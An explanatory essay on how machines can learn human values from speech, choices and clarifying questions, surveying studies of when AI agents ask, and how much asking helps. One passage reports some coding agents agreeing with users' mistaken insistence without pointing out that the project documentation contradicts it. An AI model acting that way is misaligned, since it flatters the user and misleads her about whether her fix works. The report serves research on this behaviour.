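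Looking inside someone's head may help, but what we find there also needs interpreting. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he bets confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Reading the program she follows would show which, as long as a variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that. Brain states have no labels, so an observer would have to interpret them much as Lewis's interpreter interprets Karl's words.

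Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for people in general, even if it fits Karl, the person being interpreted, less well. He compares people to pocket calculators. A state in one model of calculator stands for a stored number because of what that state normally does in that model, so it stands for the same number even in a faulty calculator where it does something else. By the same reasoning, a man's "I want to save" could express a real wish to save even if he never acts on it, because of what the same state normally does in other people.

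### Why cake does not settle it

Economists have a similar problem with choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even if everyone is perfectly rational. The reason is that people's happiness may depend on the options they had as well as on the one they took. In their most extreme example, a woman always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option:

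u(death | death only) > u(cake | cake or death) > u(death | cake or death)

Here u is her happiness with the outcome before the bar, given the options after it. Asking whether she would like to have the choice doesn't help, because cake would then be available and she would take it. We rule out this account of her by common sense rather than by her choices.

More ordinary cases are harder to dismiss. Kőszegi and Rabin report that most people in experiments would rather have $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each, which suggests that they don't mind coming out behind. But in a survey about settling disputes, people said they would be less satisfied if the other side got more, even when their own share was the same. Both findings could be right, because people may dislike being behind but feel even worse about depriving a stranger to avoid it. Their choices would then never reveal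 the dislike, but what they say could, if we trust it.

Choices alone also cannot show whether someone has made a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes a woman who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails she favours heads in the same way, but if she has seen no flips she takes the bet with the higher total. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she must think that a run of heads makes tails more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

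Once we know this, we can also learn which fruit she prefers. After three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on the side she thinks more likely. This is a poor way to get oranges, but it suggests that she prefers them.

Someone who bets against a streak may believe the gambler's fallacy, that the streak is due to end, or she may enjoy betting against streaks. Either would explain all the same choices. Kőszegi and Rabin say that only psychological interpretation can separate mistakes from other behaviour. They favour the fallacy as the explanation because it helps predict what she will do in new situations, while the alternative needs odd new preferences to match each result. They also recommend measuring happiness directly, which often means asking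 people how happy they are.

### Taking people at their word

A defender of testimony can accept all this and reply that it is enough to assume that people who speak sincerely usually want roughly what they say they want. This assumption is normative, but it is far shorter than a list of human biases, and most people already make it.

Speech can also help us test assumptions about people's honesty and competence. If people mostly want what they say they want and mostly pursue what they want, their words should predict their actions, as they often do. If words and actions were unrelated, at least one of these assumptions would be wrong. However, words and actions would match just as well if people usually said and did the opposite of what they wanted. The man who says he likes the sword and tries to get it may be honest and competent, or he may want the iPhone, mislead others about it and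 act against his own wishes. If we trust what he says, we can infer from his actions that he is competent at getting gifts, rather than assuming it separately.

Trusting what people say also lets us connect judgements about them that would otherwise be separate. Alice's objection to killing animals explains what she orders in restaurants, why she avoids leather shoes and why she won't go fishing with her uncle. If she had never mentioned it, her friend might have put these down to three unrelated tastes. He can also check the remark against what she does. Discussing Davidson in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, Stokhof notes that even a perennial liar can be found out, because what people say is linked to what they do.

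But we can learn what someone wants from their sincere speech only if we know what their words mean. Suppose "want" meant "want to avoid", and Alice got every action except speech backwards. She could sincerely say "I want the café", hoping to avoid it, and then walk there. Her words and steps would be the same as if she wanted to go there and acted normally. The principle of charity rules this out, and so does the way children learn "want", from people who reach for what they say they want. But the argument from learning assumes that those people don't get their actions backwards too.

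Observers also have to work out from behaviour who is speaking "sincerely". Armstrong notes that a normative assumption can adjust probabilities instead of settling the matter, so observers don't need a complete list of exceptions. Suppose the odds are even that a man likes his present, and that what people say about their presents is right four times in five. If he says he likes it, the probability that he does rises to 0.80. Three independent remarks would raise it to 0.98. But if he makes all three to the aunt who gave it to him, they aren't independent, and the probability should stay close to 0.80, just as Alice's second weekend of spending might add nothing to the first. An observer using the simple version of the assumption would treat the three remarks as independent and be overconfident.

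Sincere statements can also conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If a woman sincerely gives one answer before the argument and the opposite answer afterwards, and we trust sincere speech, we have reason to accept both. Lewis suggests two ways to describe someone when several interpretations fit her equally well. We could credit her only with the attitudes that all the interpretations share, so that she has no preference between the two answers. Or we could credit her with the attitudes from every interpretation, so that she has two contradictory preferences.

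## What can a machine that learns values gain by asking?

An observer who trusts sincere speech still has to wait for Alice to say something useful, but a machine that is trying to help her can ask. It can aim the question at whatever it most needs to know, though it needs a normative assumption to interpret her answer, as it would for anything else she says. Each question takes up her time, so the machine has to decide which ones are worth asking.

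### Bits and minutes

Suppose Alice tells an assistant to book her a table for dinner without saying where, and it considers four restaurants equally likely. Information theory measures this uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With four restaurants, the uncertainty is two bits. If two of them are north of the river, an honest answer to "Is it north of the river?" removes one bit.

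An answer that is wrong 10% of the time removes only about half as much:

1 − (0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

If the errors are random slips, such as tapping the wrong button, asking again helps. Two answers remove 0.74 bits of uncertainty on average, and if both are "yes", the probability that Alice wants to eat in the north rises from 0.90 to 0.99. But suppose the errors come from one person in ten who always misreports, perhaps out of embarrassment at preferring the cheap side of town. That person's second answer will match the first, so the answers remove only 0.53 bits in total, however often the assistant asks.

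Removing uncertainty doesn't always help, though. If the assistant asked whether Alice avoids meat on principle or because she dislikes the taste, it might learn a whole bit about her and still book the same restaurant. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore use a rule from decision theory that depends on what the machine would do with the answer:

net value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

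The machine asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a net value above zero. Suppose the right booking saves Alice 20 minutes and a wrong one saves her none.

| What the assistant does first | Chance of the right restaurant | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Books at once | 0.25 | 5 minutes |
| Gets one answer that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.45 | 9 minutes |
| Gets one honest answer | 0.50 | 10 minutes |
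| Gets two honest answers | 1.00 | 20 minutes |

If an interruption takes 1 minute of Alice's time, the assistant should ask, because the first answer has a net value of 4 minutes if it is honest and 3 if it is unreliable. If an interruption takes 6 minutes, one honest answer isn't worth it, but two are, because together they gain 15 minutes and take 12. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it wouldn't ask unless it could offer all four restaurants in one multiple-choice question.

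To apply the rule, they had a language model estimate how likely each goal was, imagine the person's possible replies and estimate again after each one. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. One alternative, asking until the model was confident enough, ignores how serious a mistake would be. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the same level of confidence could justify another question about the illness but not about the animal.

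The researchers set the burden of each question themselves, but a real assistant would have to estimate it. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that reactions to being asked seemed to vary more between people than between tasks. The burden also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several tasks. When an agent looks something up itself, the person is free to help with the other tasks.

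### Off switches and red keys

People also reveal what they want without answering questions, for example by pushing a robot's arm aside. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how one formula could cover demonstrations, corrections, commands and much else. It treats each of them as a choice. The robot has to work out what else the person could have done, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. It then assumes that

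P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour the choice stands for)

where β measures how reliably people choose the better option, as in Baker and colleagues' model.

Suppose a woman switches off a cleaning robot as it heads for her rug, when she could have let it cross. Beforehand, the robot assigns equal probability to crossing being two points worse for her than stopping and to its being two points better. With β set to 1, she would switch it off 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so her doing so raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 88%. But if the robot had crossed the rug without her noticing, it would be wrong to infer that she doesn't mind, because she made no choice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that can't see a person's options can misjudge them.

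The formula also helps a robot interpret commands. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay put. A robot can also use the formula to decide what kind of help to request. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, but comparisons between two options were better later, for fine-tuning.

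In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe CLIPS, a program that infers a person's goal from both her instructions and her actions. It extends Ying and colleagues' model of requests in a maze by also helping the person. If she asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS uses her movements so far to infer which one would be useful to her. In a simulated household, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the program has to infer that it should fetch three of each.

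| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, 30 maze problems | Probability given to the true goal, 25 household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The 100 people who tried the maze problems averaged 0.67. There were four possible gems, so the program did little better than guessing when it used only actions. People did far better without words in Ying and colleagues' earlier mazes, but they saw the whole journey, whereas a helper has to act partway through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to vary how much the words and movements revealed, so the figures don't measure how often people need both in ordinary life.

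CLIPS updates its beliefs only on what the person does and says. If it also treated its own behaviour as part of her plan, it might take its own inaction as evidence that she wanted a gem she could reach alone. CLIPS cannot ask which red key she means, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left asking such questions to future work.

### Do language models ask?

Language models can easily ask questions, but early ones seldom did so unprompted. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) reports that when a request left something out, the leading models of the time tended to answer straight away or hedge. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One example was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions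 when asked to judge ambiguity, but when given the same questions to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. The prompt in the second test told the models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking.

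More recent tests use *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted part of the instructions from tasks that agents could at least partly do, then let the agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. The 285 altered tasks came from three existing tests. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

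| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking usually helped. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 47% of the altered tool-use tasks without asking questions and 78% when it asked them, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. It solved all of them with full instructions, but the researchers had picked tasks that it could solve.

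Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they described a supervisor available to answer questions, it asked 266 and its average score rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 put to the executive. The model seems to have dropped mostly the less useful questions, as Dong and colleagues' rule would recommend when a user's time is scarce.

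A model that can ask good questions may still rarely ask them. On a test of difficult searches described in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), Qwen3.6-Max asked roughly one question for every 14 tasks. Its questions scored 94.7% and 89.5% on two measures of quality, but it completed only 12.3% of the tasks.

### Answers that come too late

An answer helps less once the agent has done the work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information at set points in a task, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts at the tool-use tasks succeeded, for agents missing either the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use).

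| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that is wrong about the goal can waste every step, whereas one that doesn't know which file to use may find it by looking around. But these tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so 10% of the way through means the first or second step. In effect, the result for goals means that the agent should ask before it starts. Answers after the halfway point sometimes helped, although Gulati and colleagues write that they are worse than none. In the code repairs, telling agents about a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

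They then let three models ask questions at any point during office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two asked about halfway through on average, too late for an answer to help much in clarifying a goal. Pu and colleagues had found rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on tasks from the same office test. The order is the same but the rates are very different, so a model's rate of asking means little without the details of the test.

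Agents can also ask in time and then fail to use the answer. *FinInteract* (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions about financial reports. The models usually identified the kind of ambiguity and asked about it, yet none answered more than 44% of the questions correctly. Making them ask four rounds of questions lowered their accuracy. When the researchers supplied the missing context, every model they tried this with scored 93% to 95%. The value of a question therefore depends on what the machine will do with the answer, which may be worse than the best action, the one the rule assumes it will take.

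### "Your call"

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sorts agents' questions by what is wrong with them. Some are redundant because the agent already has the answer or could find it, others come at the wrong moment, and some are unanswerable because the user cannot know. A reply to an unanswerable question should not change the agent's beliefs, but the user may give one anyway. A shop owner asked to choose between two database formats she has never heard of may pick the first just to move on, and the agent may record this as her preference.

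The simulated users in most tests are unrealistically helpful. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that earlier tests largely assumed a cooperative user or a single exchange. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a more realistic user, a busy colleague who dislikes long interviews. If an agent sends several unrelated questions at once, the colleague answers one or tells it to slow down. If it asks about technical details that don't matter to the goal, the colleague says "your call" or "use your judgment". GPT-5.2 would struggle with such a user. In Pu and colleagues' study, a judge model found fault with the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common fault across all the models was asking several things at once.

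"Your call" is also ambiguous. A user who says it may have no preference, or may have one but no time to explain it. An agent that treats the reply as permission to do anything will be wrong if the user does have a preference.

Users sometimes have no settled goal to discover. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real coding sessions by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user kept a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. Other users left decisions to the agent or changed their goals partway through. If a user's goal changes, an honest answer given at the start may be out of date an hour later, so the agent would need to check again at points where a change would waste a lot of work.

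### Rewarding good questions

Companies can train models to ask more often. Anthropic, for example, puts its Claude models in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause rather than assume. It wants the models to look up what they can and ask about preferences or intentions that only the user can clarify.

*SpeakRL* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for asking at the right time and for the quality of its questions, as graded by another model. After training on 25,000 artificial conversations, the model's success rate was 80% higher than before and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4.0's.

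If a grader rewards questions whether or not they help, though, a model may learn to ask too many. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) ties the reward more closely to the result. A simulated user is given one reading of an ambiguous question and must find the answer by talking to the assistant. The assistant can ask what the user means, or answer several readings in one reply and let the user pick the relevant one. Whether asking is better depends on how much it would improve the user's final answer. This is close to Dong and colleagues' rule, but the model learns when to ask through practice instead of calculating it each time.

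Simulated users in such training have a definite meaning in mind and can report it. A model trained with them may learn to accept whatever a user says, even when the user is wrong about the facts. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents with users who insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six replies each, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along without pointing out the contradiction. OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning it every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same every time in one program for running agents and half the time in another, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the model alone.

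Six replies are a small sample, but the problem matters for a value learner. Someone who insists on a faulty fix presumably wants working software. An agent that agrees without pointing out the fault does what she says but not what she wants, and her satisfied reply will then look like evidence that it understood her.

### What deployed assistants ask about

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the hardest tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%. Asking more on harder tasks is sensible, but it doesn't show that Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic says some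 of the questions may have been unnecessary.

Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Claude classified the reasons itself, and nobody could check its classifications by hand for privacy reasons. If they are roughly right, most stops were about how to do the job or what Claude needed for it, and few would have told it much about what the user cares about in general.

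When Claude offers a choice between approaches, the options it lists influence the answer. A user who picks the second of three plans has shown that she prefers it to the other two, but she might have preferred a fourth that Claude didn't list. Jeon and colleagues' formula handles this correctly as long as the machine records which options it offered. If it records only that she likes the second plan, it will later treat her choice among three plans as an absolute preference.

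OpenAI also has to balance asking questions against letting its models work independently. In its rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains these rules, OpenAI expects agents to fill gaps in their instructions themselves while taking care over side effects in the real world. An agent should ask before deleting files because the possible loss is large and hard to undo, whereas a wrong guess about how to sort them would take a few seconds to fix.

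Users also explain what they want after seeing a first attempt. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool that hid the conversations themselves. A team at Stanford found that friction was common but often useful, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A quick draft can therefore take the place of a question, especially for someone who can't describe what she wants but recognises it when she sees it. This works badly when the first attempt takes a lot of time or money, or can't be undone.

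### Interviews about preferences

A machine can also interview people before it starts helping them. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Li, Tamkin and colleagues on eliciting human preferences with language models. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses a simple interviewer of this kind as a baseline and includes its instructions. The interviewer asks one question at a time about how the user wants information presented, such as how much detail they prefer on a scale from 1 to 5. It then writes a short profile for another assistant to use.

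Questions like these are easy to answer, but people may make up a preference on the spot, as they seemed to in the anchoring experiment. Someone who has never thought about technical vocabulary will probably choose 3. The instructions offer some protection by requiring the interviewer to record what the user said in support of each preference and leave out any that aren't strong. This works only if users admit when they have no strong preference. An interviewer could check by asking again later in different words, and drop any preference that changed with the wording.

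The form of the question can also make answers more flattering. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chatbot they had just used. Asked for a rating, many people gave a perfect 5. When a model estimated ratings from the same people's interviews, the scores were more spread out and included many 1s and 2s. The paper takes this as support for the view that interviews better reveal what people really think. That may be so, since complaints are easier to make in conversation, but the model estimating the ratings may also have been harsher than the people were.

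People also have preferences about how a system asks them questions. The participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* began to form such preferences. A follow-up study built profiles of these preferences over several days, but with only three people.

### What readers say and what they click

Online services usually have far more clicks than answers from users. Search engines have long used clicks as a sign of what people want, partly because clicks on adverts bring in money. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) warns that the usual term for this, "implicit feedback", covers both behaviour people intend as a signal and behaviour they barely notice.

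*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with the articles they clicked. For 77% of readers, the topic they clicked most was among their stated interests. The figure was still 62% when the researchers shuffled the stated interests between readers, because many people like the same popular topics. Overall, the topics readers named were a poor match for the topics they mostly read. The researchers divided the number of topics on both lists by the number on either, and the average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. With four topics on each list, a reader would score 0.14 if one topic matched and 0.33 if two did.

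The readers' statements were therefore informative but left out much of what the readers clicked on. Some may have forgotten an interest, or clicked on a story because it was the day's big news. People can click only on what the service shows them, so their clicks also partly reflect its earlier guesses.

Other mismatches look more like Alice and the donuts. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. Participants also divided ten coins among types of content to show what they wanted in their feeds. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. The reactions were quick and the coin choices were considered, so part of the gap may come from the time people had to think rather than from a difference between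 behaviour and words.

A service that learned only from clicks would give such a person more low-quality news, and one that learned only from the coins might offer serious reporting that they never open. The conflict is a good reason to ask, because the possible answers would lead to different feeds. The service could show the person what they have been opening and ask whether they want more of it, though companies that profit from clicks have a reason not to ask. OpenAI says it aims to optimise its models' responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. To tell which time benefits users, it would need to know more than how long they spent, such as what they say when they look back on it.

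### Beyond the current request

When Alice's assistant asks which restaurant she means, her answer can settle the matter, and she will notice if the assistant books the wrong one. Most of the tests above also had a correct answer. The researchers hid a fact and checked whether the machine recovered it. They can't check in the same way whether a machine has learned someone's values, because they have no correct answer to compare with, only more of what the person says and does.

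Questions about values are also easy to undervalue, because much of their benefit can come in later tasks. Whether Alice objects to killing animals may not affect tonight's booking, so a machine that considers only the current task will never ask her. But suppose the answer would save her half a minute on each of her next 100 choices about food, shoes and holidays. If asking takes one minute, she saves 49 minutes overall.

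Mistakes about values also carry over to later choices. If the assistant misunderstands which restaurant she means, it spoils one evening, but if it wrongly records that she objects to killing animals, it may never show her a steakhouse again. She will then have no occasion to correct it, because she can't choose or reject what she never sees. Over the 100 choices above, a wrong record that wasted five minutes each time would waste 500 minutes. Even if only one record in ten were wrong, the expected loss of 50 minutes would exceed the expected gain of 45 minutes from correct ones.

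The assistant can reduce this risk by letting her read and edit its record, and by occasionally offering something she won't want according to that record. It should also ask again when her behaviour conflicts with the record. If she orders a steak, she may have changed her mind, made an exception for her birthday or never objected in the first place, and each would lead to a different record.
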